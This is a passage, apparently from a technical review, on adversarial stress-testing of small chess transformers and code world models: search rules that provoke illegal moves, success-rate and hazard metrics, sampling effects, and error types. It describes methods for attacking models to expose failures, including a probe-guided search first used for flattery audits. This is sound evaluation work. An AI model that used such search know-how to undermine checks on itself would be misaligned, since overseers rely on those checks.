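V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × max V(s′)

Here r(s) is the score at the current turn, and s′ stands for the continuations that the audit had tried. In the chess test, r could be 1 for an illegal reply and 0 otherwise. A position five turns before a failure would have a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even though its own score was 0. A pawn push would therefore get credit for preparing a promotion that later led to an illegal reply.

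Jao and Lampinen then trained a linear probe to predict this value from the model's activations, and used the probe to decide which conversations to keep. This raised the highest score by another 0.06 to 0.10, about as much as using a large language model to rank the conversations. The probe needed no further model calls, while ranking with the language model took 288 per audit. As a next step, Jao and Lampinen suggest Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches that look best so far.

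Their value probe learns directly which internal states tend to come before failures, whereas BSO's probe predicts the board position, and an error there may have nothing to do with the next move. A value probe may therefore work in chess even though BSO does not, but somebody would have to test this, because flattery builds up over a conversation and an illegal chess move may not develop in the same way.

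Training such a probe requires examples of failures, which are scarce for the best networks. Jao and Lampinen had the same difficulty with well-behaved language models. They took audits of a model with 4 billion parameters, ran the same conversations through larger models, and trained probes on the resulting activations. On models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, these probes worked as well as probes trained on the larger models' own audits. In chess, one could similarly collect failures from a network trained on 500,000 games, where they are plentiful, and use them to guide a search against the Lichess network. The collection on Hugging Face contains both networks.

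## Measuring how often and how soon the model fails

An attack success rate gives the same weight to an illegal reply on the model's second turn as to one on its seventieth. To tell these apart, the tester has to record the length of each run as well as its result. The tester can then use four measures, each of which leaves out some information.

### Four measures

If F of the N runs in a test end in a failure, the attack success rate is F/N. This rate doesn't show how soon the model failed or how many chances the adversary had to make it fail. Suppose two models are each tested in ten runs. The first fails on its fifth reply in five runs and checkmates the adversary on its tenth reply in the other five. The second fails on its fortieth reply in five runs and reaches a draw on its sixtieth in the other five. Both have an attack success rate of 50%, but the first gave 75 replies in total and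 the second gave 500.

The cumulative success curve gives, for each move number n, the share of all runs in which the model has failed by that move:

C(n) = (runs with a failure at or before move n) / N

Balogh and Jelasity plot this curve for every network and every search rule. It rises from zero to the attack success rate, and a steep early rise means quick failures. A flat stretch is harder to interpret because most of the games may be over. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 runs, 100 have failed by move 60 and 700 have ended in checkmate or a draw. If 20 of the remaining 200 fail in the next ten moves, the curve rises by only two percentage points, although a tenth of the games still in progress have failed.

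Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, separates these two effects. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine language models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change the answer. The central quantity is the hazard h(t), the probability of failing at turn t among conversations that have not failed before. The probability of getting past turn t without a failure is then

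S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

All their conversations had the same eight-turn limit. A chess game can end under the rules after 30 moves or after 300, so the model has more chances to fail in some games than in others. A tester should therefore plot the hazard, which is the probability of failing at each move given no earlier failure, beside the cumulative failure curve.

Mean sequence length is the average number of moves, counting both players, after the warm-up prefix. Balogh and Jelasity average over all runs, whether or not the adversary succeeds, and treat longer runs against the same adversary as a sign of a more resilient model. But a run may also be short because it ended in a quick checkmate rather than a quick failure. Against the next-token network trained on ten million random games, runs last 51.5 moves on average with IMO, the rule that looks for likely illegal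 replies, and 46.7 with SMM, which plays the moves the model itself ranks highest. SMM succeeds less than a fifth as often as IMO, even though its shorter runs would suggest a stronger attack.

The last measure, failures per model move, divides the number of failures by the number of replies the model gave:

failures per model move = F / (total replies) = attack success rate / (mean replies per run)

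For the two imaginary models it is 5/75, or 6.7%, and 5/500, or 1%. Balogh and Jelasity do not report this measure, but readers can estimate it from their success rates and mean lengths. It is the easiest of the four to compare with the share of legal moves in ordinary games. However, it averages over the whole run, and the risk of failure may change a great deal as a game goes on. In *ChessArena* (2025), a tournament between language models, illegal moves became rarer later in the game, when fewer pieces were left. In many of Balogh and Jelasity's networks, they became more common once a game had passed 150 moves.

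Failures per game and failures per move can rank models differently. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and game-playing tests for language models, reports both for chess. A model may retry after an illegal move, and forfeits only after ten in a row on the same turn. Qwen2.5-72B made 0.265 illegal moves per turn and forfeited 6.9% of its games. GPT-4o-mini made fewer, 0.172 per turn, but forfeited 38.9% of its games because it was worse at correcting itself. The adversarial test allows no retries, so the two measures can rank models differently only when the models' runs differ in length.

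### One network in full

On unseen random games, the next-token network trained on ten million random games makes a legal move 99.86% of the time, an error rate of 0.14%. With greedy decoding, the five search rules give these results:

| Rule | Attack success rate | Mean moves after the prefix | Model replies per run | Failures per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | 97.2% | 51.5 | 25.8 | 3.8% |
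| BSO | 54.1% | 43.9 | 22.0 | 2.5% |
| RM | 67.3% | 106.5 | 53.3 | 1.3% |
| AD | 51.6% | 96.7 | 48.4 | 1.1% |
| SMM | 17.2% | 46.7 | 23.4 | 0.7% |

The last two columns are estimates. For IMO, the calculation is

51.5 / 2 = 25.75 replies per run

0.972 / 25.75 = 0.0377 failures per reply

0.0377 / 0.0014 ≈ 27

When IMO attacks it, the network fails on roughly 4% of its replies, about 27 times its ordinary error rate. If the risk were the same on every reply, half of all runs would have failed by the network's 18th reply. At the ordinary rate, that would take almost 500 replies.

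The factor of 27 is approximate, and it may be too high because the attack success rate includes false endings and the ordinary error rate may not. IMO caused an illegal move in 44.5% of runs and a false ending in 50.2%. If only illegal moves count, the network fails on 1.7% of its replies, about 12 times the ordinary rate.

Those two shares add up to 94.7%, which is 2.5 points short of the total. For random moves, 67.3% of runs fail, but the same breakdown accounts for only 25.7%. Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the difference. The difference is largest for the rules with the longest runs, so the breakdown may leave out failures that come after move 150.

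Comparing the rules with one another avoids this difficulty because the success rate counts failures the same way for all of them. Per reply, IMO causes about three times as many failures as random moves and five times as many as SMM.

The per-reply column also changes the ranking. BSO, which tries to make the decoded board position as wrong as possible, succeeds in fewer runs than random moves but causes about twice as many failures per reply. Its runs are less than half as long, even though 46% of them end without a failure. BSO seems to lead to positions where the game soon ends, which leaves fewer replies in which the network could fail. Most of its recorded successes against this network are false endings, which suggests that the network often ends a game too early in the same kind of position. BSO is still a poor attack by the usual standard, but much of the lead that random moves have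 over it comes from their longer games.

### Strong players end the game early

Differences in the number of chances to fail matter even more when a tester compares models. A model that plays well may checkmate a careless adversary within a few dozen moves, which ends the game. A game against a weaker model lasts longer, so the adversary gets many more attempts to cause an illegal move. As a result, a good player can look more reliable about the rules than it is.

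Random moves succeeded in 10.7% of runs against the next-token network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, and in 67.3% of runs against the network trained on 10 million random games. The Lichess runs lasted 50.4 moves on average, less than half as long as the random-game runs. The Lichess network fails on about 0.4% of its replies and the random-game network on about 1.3%. The attack success rate is about six times as high for the random-game network, but the failure rate per reply is only about three times as high. If the Lichess network had given as many replies as the random-game network and still failed on 0.4% of them, random moves would have succeeded in about 20% of runs.

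Balogh and Jelasity do not say how the unsuccessful runs ended, so that the Lichess network was winning them is only inferred from their lengths. Two studies of language models make the inference more plausible. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play Black against an opponent that moved at random, as in the RM runs. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 of its games by checkmate, in 40.1 moves on average. Qwen2.5-Max drew 96.7% of its games, which lasted 197.4 moves on average, just below the limit of 200. In *ChessArena*, weaker models also typically played longer games than stronger ones. Both studies tested large language models, many of which could see the board or a list of legal moves, so they support a general link between stronger play and shorter games but do not prove it for these small networks.

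Against a network trained on the Lichess games to spread its probability over all legal moves, which gives it no reason to prefer good ones, RM runs last 131.7 moves, and the success rate rises from 10.7% to 91.4%. Longer runs give the network more chances to fail, but this cannot explain the whole increase, because the success rate per reply also rises, from 0.4% to 1.4%.

A tester can give every model the same number of chances to fail by fixing the total number of replies in advance, say at 25,000, and starting from a new prefix whenever a game ends. The models may still face different kinds of positions. A model that always wins by move 50 faces few long endgames, and soundness also covers those. The tester can reach some of them by using longer warm-up prefixes.

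### When the model samples its replies

The results so far come from greedy decoding. Balogh and Jelasity also tried top-k sampling with k = 4 and top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

Most attacks succeed more often with sampling than with greedy decoding. Some increase is expected, because sampling can select an illegal token even when it isn't the most likely one. Top-p usually helps the weaker attacks more than top-k does. Against the ten-million-game network, random moves succeed in 80.4% of runs with top-p and SMM in 40.8%.

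In Balogh and Jelasity's results, IMO does slightly worse against top-k sampling than against greedy decoding for all four networks trained on the ten million random games, although they write that all attacks do better against top-k sampling. The largest drop, from 98.8% to 95.9%, is for the network that combines the legal-distribution objective with a joint probe.

They also argue from these results that IMO finds weak regions in the model's knowledge, not just isolated errors. IMO ranks moves by the single most likely illegal reply, which suits greedy decoding. If it found only positions where one illegal reply was slightly more likely than any legal one, a model that samples its replies would often choose a legal move. Yet against the ten-million-game network, IMO succeeds in 95.8% of runs with top-k sampling and 97.8% with top-p. Sampling also leads each run through a different sequence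 of moves, so IMO must be finding failures in many different games.

This supports their conclusion but is not decisive, because a sampling model has many chances to fail during a run, which helps even weak attacks. AD, which plays the moves the model considers least likely, rises from 51.6% with greedy decoding to 97.3% with top-p, almost equal to IMO. Against the Lichess network, SMM reaches 62.3% with top-k, close to IMO's 65.4%. A more direct test would sample the model's reply to each sequence that led to a failure a few hundred times, then do the same for slightly altered sequences. If the model is weak in that region, illegal replies would be common for both the original and the altered sequences.

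### Without an adversary, and with another architecture

When the model writes both sides unaided, the share of games with a failure ranges from 26.3%, for the ten-million-game network, to 97.5% among the 24 GPT-2 networks.

Even a 26.3% failure rate is higher than the network's accuracy on test games would suggest. Balogh and Jelasity do not report how long these games last, but SMM's runs should be a fair guide because White's moves there are nearly the same. At 46.7 moves per game, the network would fail on about 0.56% of its moves, four times its error rate on test games. Some of these failures may be false endings, and the network's own games may also drift away from the test set's uniformly random games.

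All twelve networks trained to spread their probability over the legal moves fail in at least 86.6% of unaided games. The one trained on the Lichess games makes legal moves 99.98% of the time on test data. At that rate, less than 3% of games with 140 further moves would contain a mistake, but the network fails in 91.6% of unaided games, probably in large part because they run longer than the games it saw in training.

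These faults also occur outside GPT-2, as none of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 LLaMA networks is sound. IMO again has the highest success rate against each of the twelve networks trained on random games, never below 97.9%. Its lowest rate across all 24 is 64.6%, against a Lichess network trained with a joint probe.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the LLaMA networks are even less sound than the GPT-2 ones. For the Lichess network trained by next-token prediction alone, IMO's success rate is just under 40% with GPT-2 and 65.9% with LLaMA, while that of random moves is 10.7% with GPT-2 and 22.9% with LLaMA. But against networks trained on ten million random games to predict the full set of legal moves, random moves succeed slightly less often with LLaMA (83.9% of runs) than with GPT-2 (87.4%). The replication shows that the failures are not limited to one architecture, but both designs are transformers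 and all 48 networks are small, so it leaves open how much size would help.

### How precise are 1,000 runs?

With 1,000 runs, chance alone can shift a success rate by a few percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate p is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

For the ten-million-game network this gives 97.2% ± 1.0 points for IMO, 67.3% ± 2.9 for random moves, 54.1% ± 3.1 for BSO, 51.6% ± 3.1 for AD and 17.2% ± 2.3 for SMM. IMO's lead is far too large to be due to chance. BSO's 2.5-point lead over AD could easily be due to chance, since the margin for a difference between two independent rates of this size is about 4.4 points. When both rules start from the same prefixes, a tester can compare them more precisely by counting the prefixes on which only one of them succeeded.

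The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. A thousand runs are enough for most of these rates, but the formula is still unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. When IMO succeeds in all 1,000 runs, as it does against several networks, the calculated margin is zero. It is better to find the true rates that would make 1,000 successes in a row unlikely. Any rate below 99.7% would produce them less than 5% of the time. For o3's 30 checkmates in 30 games, the same reasoning excludes only rates below about 90%.

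Runs may also resemble one another. The 1,000 prefixes are all different, but human players favour a small number of openings, so many prefixes from human games probably lead to similar positions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error of a language-model test. Treating similar openings as one group would also widen the intervals for the human-game networks. The three seeds in the sampling experiments do not remove the problem, because they reuse the same prefixes.

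None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network for each combination of architecture, dataset and training method, and a second network with different random starting weights might have other weaknesses. When two training methods differ by only a few points, determining which is better would require training several networks with each method, not just more runs against the same two networks.

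## Checking a model that seems to pass

A low attack success rate may mean that a model rarely breaks the rules, or that the search has not reached the positions where it does. One of the two GPT-2 networks that came closest to passing was trained by next-token prediction on 16 million human games from Lichess. IMO, the rule that looks for likely illegal replies, succeeded in about 39% of runs against this network, while random moves succeeded in 10.7%. Each of these runs began with an opening from the network's training data.

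### Unfamiliar openings

Balogh and Jelasity tested this network again from random legal openings that do not occur in its training data. These openings had 20, 40 or 60 moves, counting both players, with 1,000 openings of each length. The familiar openings had ten moves.

| Search rule | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
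| RM (random moves) | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| AD (least likely moves) | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| BSO (largest probe error) | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| SMM (most likely moves) | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

After 60 random moves, IMO succeeds more than twice as often as it does from familiar openings, and random moves succeed almost five times as often. The same pattern holds for the other Lichess network that came close to passing, which was trained with a joint probe. IMO's success rate against it rises from about 35% to 65.9%, 73.5% and 79.7%. Random openings are strange but legal, so all these failures count against soundness.

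Balogh and Jelasity suggest the network looked sound because it plays well. A network trained on human games gives most of its probability to the few moves a good player might choose. Its replies keep the game close to its training games, even when White plays oddly. A long random opening takes the game so far from human play that a few good replies cannot bring it back.

The results for SMM fit this explanation. SMM also plays the moves the network ranks highest, so both sides try to play sensibly after a random opening. Accordingly, its success rate after 60 random moves is only six points higher than from familiar openings. The drop after 20 random moves probably has another cause. Most of SMM's successes from familiar openings were false endings, and a position reached by random play may not look like one where a human would resign.

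However, the random openings are also longer than the familiar ones, and Balogh and Jelasity did not test human openings of 20, 40 or 60 moves. A longer opening gives the network more moves to keep track of before its first reply. It may also leave the network in a worse position, so that it needs longer to win and has more chances to make an illegal move.

These increases give a rough idea of how much length matters. Going from 20 to 40 random moves adds about 12 points to IMO's success rate, or 0.6 points per move. The shortest random openings are ten moves longer than the familiar ones, which at that rate would add only six points, but the actual increase is 28. Most of that increase is therefore probably due to the unfamiliar positions, unless extra moves have a much larger effect early in the game.

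A tester could settle the question by using human and random openings of 10, 20, 40 and 60 moves. Comparing human and random openings of the same length would show the effect of unfamiliarity, and comparing human openings of different lengths would show the effect of length. The tester should also report failures per reply, because some openings may lead to longer games.

### Unfamiliar games of ordinary length

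Walker and Lyons have made a comparison of this kind for a different task. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full state of the game after every move, and then tested them on human games, on random games, and on random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. Their largest transformer, with about 37 million parameters, gave these results:

| Test games | Game states predicted exactly | Games with every state correct |
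|---|---|---|
| Human games | 99.96% | 99.61% |
| Random games cut to human lengths | 97.38% | 76.62% |
| Random games at full length | 72.93% | 4.87% |

Unfamiliar play alone raises the error rate from 0.04% to 2.62%, a roughly 65-fold increase. The extra length of random games then raises it to about 27%. A test that changed both factors at once could not have shown how much each contributes.

Testing on human games also misses differences between networks. A transformer half the size predicts 99.86% of states exactly on human games, almost as many as the larger one, but only 92.51% on random games shortened to the same lengths. The networks' ranking can change on full-length random games. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates an internal state after each move, ranked second among the four largest networks on the shortened random games but last on the full-length ones.

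A tester who wants unfamiliar positions needs a different kind of play, not just openings that are missing from the training data, because a new human opening usually resembles thousands of others. In about 17% of the positions in the human test games, the moves played so far also occurred in a training game. When Walker and Lyons left these positions out, all four of their largest networks still predicted at least 99.93% of states exactly.

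These results come from networks that learned directly to output the board, with no adversary choosing the moves. They make it more likely that unfamiliarity matters for the Lichess network too, but we can't tell from them how much of IMO's higher success rate unfamiliarity explains.

### Games longer than any in training

Many of Balogh and Jelasity's networks suddenly become extremely unreliable once a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length of their training games. The effect is strongest in networks trained on large datasets to spread probability over all legal moves.

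In 91.4% of runs, random moves succeeded against the Lichess network trained in this way, and a typical game ended close to move 150. Balogh and Jelasity break down only 16.7 of those percentage points into illegal moves and false endings. They probably left out failures after move 150. If so, in about three quarters of all runs the network failed only once the game was longer than any in training.

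For the next-token Lichess network, the same calculation gives only 3.4% of runs, so the collapse has little effect on its results with random moves from familiar openings. It may have more effect after long random openings, because a run that starts at move 60 reaches the limit after 90 more moves, instead of the 140 it takes from move 10.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks do not use an abstract representation of the board that is independent of sequence length. A simpler explanation is the way GPT-2 encodes token position. Transformers need information about the order of their tokens, which GPT-2 provides by adding a learned vector for each place in the sequence. A game of 150 moves takes up about 300 tokens, so the vectors for later places are never trained on real moves. In a longer game, these untrained vectors could disrupt the network's predictions even if it had tracked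 the board perfectly until then.

The LLaMA networks instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that the network compares so that each comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. These networks also fail much more often after 150 moves, but some, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, can still make legal moves beyond that point. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the rotary embeddings are responsible.

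Rotary embeddings do not solve the problem of length, though. Walker and Lyons's transformer uses them too, and its accuracy on full-length random games falls steadily:

| Moves played | States predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% |

The three recurrent networks in the study also fell to zero by moves 500 to 520, so transformers' position encoding cannot be the only cause. Some of the errors are less serious than they look, because the state includes two move counters and human games provide few examples of very high move numbers. But the counters make up only four of the 75 values in each state, and the transformer gets about five wrong on average at moves 500 to 520, so some of its errors must concern the board or the rules.

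A tester can check the encoding explanation by giving a GPT-2 network a short game and numbering its tokens from 310, say, instead of from 1. If the network then fails on a game it normally handles well, the position vectors are the cause. Failures after move 150 still refute soundness, but the tester should report them separately because they may have more to do with position encoding than with chess.

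### Models that are shown the board

A chess network can make an illegal move because it has lost track of the pieces, or because it misapplies the rules to a position it has tracked correctly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested only how well a network applies the rules. Their 270-million-parameter network receives a FEN string, a standard one-line description of the current position that gives the location of every piece, whose turn it is, and any castling or en passant rights. It doesn't receive the earlier moves, so it doesn't have to track the pieces.

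The network was trained on more than 500 million positions from Lichess games to predict the move the chess engine Stockfish considered best. It then played tournaments against chess engines in standard chess and in two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Nothing prevented the network from choosing illegal moves.

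| Game | Legal moves | Chance of an illegal move in 40 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3% |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 23% |
| Horde | 95.96% | 81% |

The last column is an estimate that treats errors as independent. The network learned rules that work on boards very different from those in its training data. But its error rate is eight times as high in Chess960 as in standard chess, and about 50 times as high in Horde, even though its input always includes the board.

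The Chess960 figure also leaves out the least familiar positions, because Stockfish played the first ten turns for each side. On the starting positions, 96.45% of the network's moves were legal. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, the figure was 90.2%.

Failures in Chess960 and Horde do not count against soundness in standard chess, because no standard game can reach those starting positions. A standard game can reach a position with three white queens, since pawns can become queens, so failures there do count. Mészáros and colleagues removed positions with such extra pieces from the training data and then tested the network on 1,000 of them. In these positions, 97.2% of its moves were legal.

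They also tried 1,000 puzzles with extra pieces or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is to shield its king. Only 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, so an adversary that looked for pins would have found these errors about three times as fast as one that chose puzzles at random.

These results do not contradict those for the Lichess network, because the tests differ in too many ways. The network of Mészáros and colleagues is three times as large, it doesn't have to remember the game, and its opponents were trying to win rather than to cause an illegal move. They have released their code and trained models, so a tester could run IMO against the network to see how often an adversary can cause an illegal move.

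### What a clean result is worth

Before the tournaments, the same network made a legal move in all 1,000 ordinary positions of its test set. Yet in the standard chess tournament, 0.08% of its moves were illegal. The two results are compatible, since a model with that error rate has a 45% chance of passing 1,000 independent checks. (Mészáros and colleagues suggest that some of the tournament errors came from positions with extra pieces, so the rate in ordinary positions may be lower.)

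In general, if each independent sample reveals a failure with probability r, the chance that N samples all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ

To be 95% confident of finding at least one failure, the tester needs enough samples to bring this below 5%:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

| Probability of failure per sample | Chance that 1,000 samples miss it | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
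| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |

A thousand clean runs are therefore weak evidence against a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Strong evidence requires about 30,000 clean runs. This is practical with random moves, because a run against the next-token Lichess network takes about 0.37 seconds, so 30,000 runs would take about three hours.

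*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) states the same result as an upper limit. After N samples without a failure, the probability of failure per sample is at most ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, with 95% confidence. The limit holds only if the model was final before the samples were drawn. If the tester finds failures, retrains the model and tries the same openings again, those openings no longer count as new samples.

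The limit also applies only to the kind of play that was sampled. Finding no failures in 30,000 human games is only weak evidence about random games, because a failure that is very rare in human games may be common in random ones.

An adversarial search does not sample independently, because it chooses each move in response to what the model has done so far. IMO may examine hundreds of positions in a single run, but they are not hundreds of independent trials. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, gives the formula that replaces (1 − r)ᴺ when samples depend on one another:

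P(miss) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_N)

Here rᵢ is the probability that sample i reveals a failure, given that none of the earlier ones did. The formula is the same product used in survival analysis. It is exact, but to use it the tester would need to know every rᵢ, and the overall failure rate does not determine them.

These probabilities can vary greatly. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, for example, an adversary that keeps filling one column cannot succeed until that column is full. If the tester stopped after 900 clean steps and put N = 900 into the simple formula, the result would be falsely reassuring.

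The simple formula does apply to whole runs if the tester draws each opening independently and always uses the same search rule. r is then the probability that this rule succeeds from a random opening. If IMO failed in all 1,000 such runs, the tester could conclude that it would succeed from fewer than about 0.3% of openings. A better search might still succeed from many more. For example, a tester who had tried only BSO against the Lichess network would have greatly underestimated how easily the network fails.

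Random sampling can put an upper bound on how often a model fails in a specified kind of play. Adversarial search does not provide such a bound, but its first run may find a failure that would occur once in a million games of random play.

### Programs that pass a random check

Both of Aguilar Martín's papers study code world models, programs that describe how a game or machine behaves. A language model writes the program, and a planner uses it to look ahead and choose actions. Developers typically accept the program once it correctly predicts every step in a sample of random play.

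One of the games is a simplified form of chess on a five-by-five board, where a player normally wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals survive to move 100, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent planners. A sample of 40 random games has a 36% chance of including none that the rule decides.

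The language model GPT-5.4-mini wrote the program 20 times from instructions that left out the extra rule. Nine of the programs passed the check with 100% accuracy, in each case because the extra rule had not come up in the sample. A planner using these nine programs scored 34.5% against a planner that had the true rules, with a draw counting as half a win. Two planners with the true rules score about 50% against each other.

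Those programs may have had other faults, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written program that lacked only the extra rule. It scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for the true rules, in 2,400 games each. More than 98% of its predictions were correct in the positions the planner examined, but the errors were in positions that decided games.

Random checks worked well for smaller games. For tic-tac-toe, a program that passed the check was correct in all 5,478 reachable positions. In Connect Four, Aguilar Martín looked for a rule that was rare in random play but important in competent play, and found none. A random check is enough when random play reaches everything that matters, but a tester often can't know this in advance.

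The second paper applies the idea to simulated machines. In one experiment, a cart moves along a track with a small reward on the left and a large one behind a wall on the right. The program leaves out the wall. At one of the wall positions tested, only 1.1% of random runs touch the wall, so a check with 40 runs misses the omission 63% of the time.

A planner using this program drove the cart into the wall in all 20 trials and kept pushing until time ran out, because the program predicted that the cart would pass through. The planner's average reward was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner with the correct program. Aguilar Martín found that searching for the highest predicted reward led it directly to the program's error, although nobody designed the planner as an adversary.

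A deliberate search can quickly find errors that random play misses. Aguilar Martín wrote a program for Beacon, a game with hidden information. The program draws wrong conclusions about the hidden state in a part of the game that random play rarely reaches. It made no errors in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, yet a planner using it lost every game. An adversarial search found the fault after examining 17 states. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner also revealed it. Beacon was built to show this effect, and the same kind of search can take exponentially longer in other games.

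Finding a failure does not always lead to a repair. In the five-by-five game, GPT-5.4 models did not work out the missing rule in any of the 12 attempts in which the error messages showed the correct results. When the instructions included the rule, the models wrote it correctly at once. For the cart and a pendulum with a stop, models of the same family inferred the missing barrier in 105 of the 111 attempts where the sample included contact with it. But when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts produced the right rule. A tester should therefore repeat the whole test with new samples after a repair.

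## Sorting the failures by kind

A model is easier to repair if the tester knows what kind of mistake it makes. A chess network that moves a captured bishop is tracking the pieces incorrectly, while one that castles out of check may never have learned the rule against it. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures of their GPT-2 networks into seven types.

### The seven types

Suppose a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5. Each side has advanced a pawn two squares and brought out a knight, and White has also brought out a bishop. The model, playing Black, has 30 legal moves, but it could also make any of the seven errors:

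| Type | Example | What is wrong | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent piece | b8a6 | The knight has left b8, so the square is empty | Lost position |
| Opponent's piece | f3e5 | The knight on f3 belongs to White | Lost position |
| Immovable piece | c8g4 | Black's own pawns shut in the bishop on c8 | Either |
| Invalid direction | c6c5 | A knight cannot step straight ahead | Either |
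| Other erroneous move | e8g8 | The king castles although a bishop and a knight are in the way | Either |
| Malformed notation | g8q | The move names only one square | The notation |
| False ending | End-of-game token | Black still has 30 legal moves | Either |

"Either" means the model may have lost track of the position or may not have learned the rule. Balogh and Jelasity clearly attribute only the first two types to a wrong board position. The "either" types can also come from a wrong record of the game's history, as when a king castles after moving away and back.

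The source of a failure is often unclear. In the move c6c5, the piece on c6 is a knight, but a pawn there could make the same move. The network may have mistaken the knight for a pawn, or it may not know how knights move. To find out, the tester can give the network c6 as the starting square and read the probabilities of all the ending squares. If the network gives high probabilities to a knight's moves in other games but to a pawn's moves here, it has probably misidentified the piece.

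The seven types sometimes separate errors with the same cause. In the example, c8g4 moves the bishop through the pawn on d7 and counts as an immovable-piece error because that bishop has no legal move. The move a8a5 also goes through a pawn, on a7, but it counts as an "other" error because the rook could have gone to b8. A move that fails to address a check can also be either type, depending on whether the moved piece had a legal move that ended the check.

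Toshniwal and colleagues sorted illegal moves by the rule they broke. Their test supplied the starting square of a piece that could move, so only the ending square could be wrong. These are the errors in 1,000 prompts that used the piece moved in the actual game:

| Training games | Wrong movement for the piece | Blocked path | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
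| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With more data, the networks almost stopped confusing one kind of piece with another, but they improved more slowly on blocked paths and checks. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that recognising a blocked path or a check requires knowing where several pieces are, which the network must work out from the moves.

Like the network that Mészáros and colleagues tested, language models make illegal moves even when they are given the position, so losing track of the pieces cannot be the only source of such errors. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave several models 500 well-known positions, 500 positions reached by 20 random moves, and 500 random arrangements of pieces. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash answered with an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known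 positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves, and 51.6% of the random arrangements. GPT-5, the only model they tested at two reasoning settings, made illegal moves less often at the higher one.

In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 had an illegal-move rate of 72.0% on the random arrangements, but Pleiss and colleagues also counted malformed answers as illegal. Over all 1,500 positions, about 30% of Claude's answers were counted as illegal, including the 14.4% that were malformed, so nearly half of its recorded failures were notation errors. For Gemini, malformed answers made up only about 2% of the failures. Kolasani and colleagues found a similar problem in their tournament, where 62.1% of the language models' mistakes were replies with no recognisable action and 37.9% were illegal moves. Testers therefore need to report the two kinds of failure separately to distinguish a model that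 needs to learn chess from one that needs to learn the answer format.

### Which errors are most common

Immovable-piece errors and "other" erroneous moves are among the most common types for every network in Balogh and Jelasity's results. False endings are more common in networks trained on random games than in those trained on curated ones.

The four weaker search rules mostly produce similar mixtures of errors. IMO, which looks for likely illegal replies, more often produces immovable pieces, invalid directions and "other" erroneous moves. Balogh and Jelasity describe these as errors related to knowledge of the rules, though they also say that a lost position can cause all three. Game length may also explain part of the difference. IMO usually succeeds sooner than the other rules, so fewer of its runs pass move 150, where many networks collapse and may make errors of every kind.

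Balogh and Jelasity also recorded which piece the network tried to move in these three types of error. Networks trained on random games mostly failed on king moves, as did networks trained to spread their probability over all legal moves. Networks trained by next-token prediction on large curated datasets mostly failed on pawn moves.

King moves are difficult because the network has to check whether any enemy piece attacks the destination. Toshniwal and colleagues measured how often their network trained on 200,000 games left its king in check, using prompts that asked for a move by a randomly chosen piece:

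| Situation | King left in check | Prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| In check, another piece moves | 16 | 33 | 48% |
| Not in check, king moves | 31 | 296 | 10% |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 | 619 | 0% |

King moves account for most of these errors, but the error rate is highest for moves by other pieces when the king is in check. Only 33 prompts are of this kind, so they add fewer errors to the total.

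The pawn result needs the same caution. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) found that pawns make about 30% of the moves in human games and kings about 12%. The GPT-2 chess model tested there had its lowest error rate on pawn moves. A network that imitates human players moves pawns often, so pawns could account for most of its failures even if each pawn move were unlikely to fail. The tester should therefore divide the number of failures for each piece by the number of times the network tried to move it.

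### False endings

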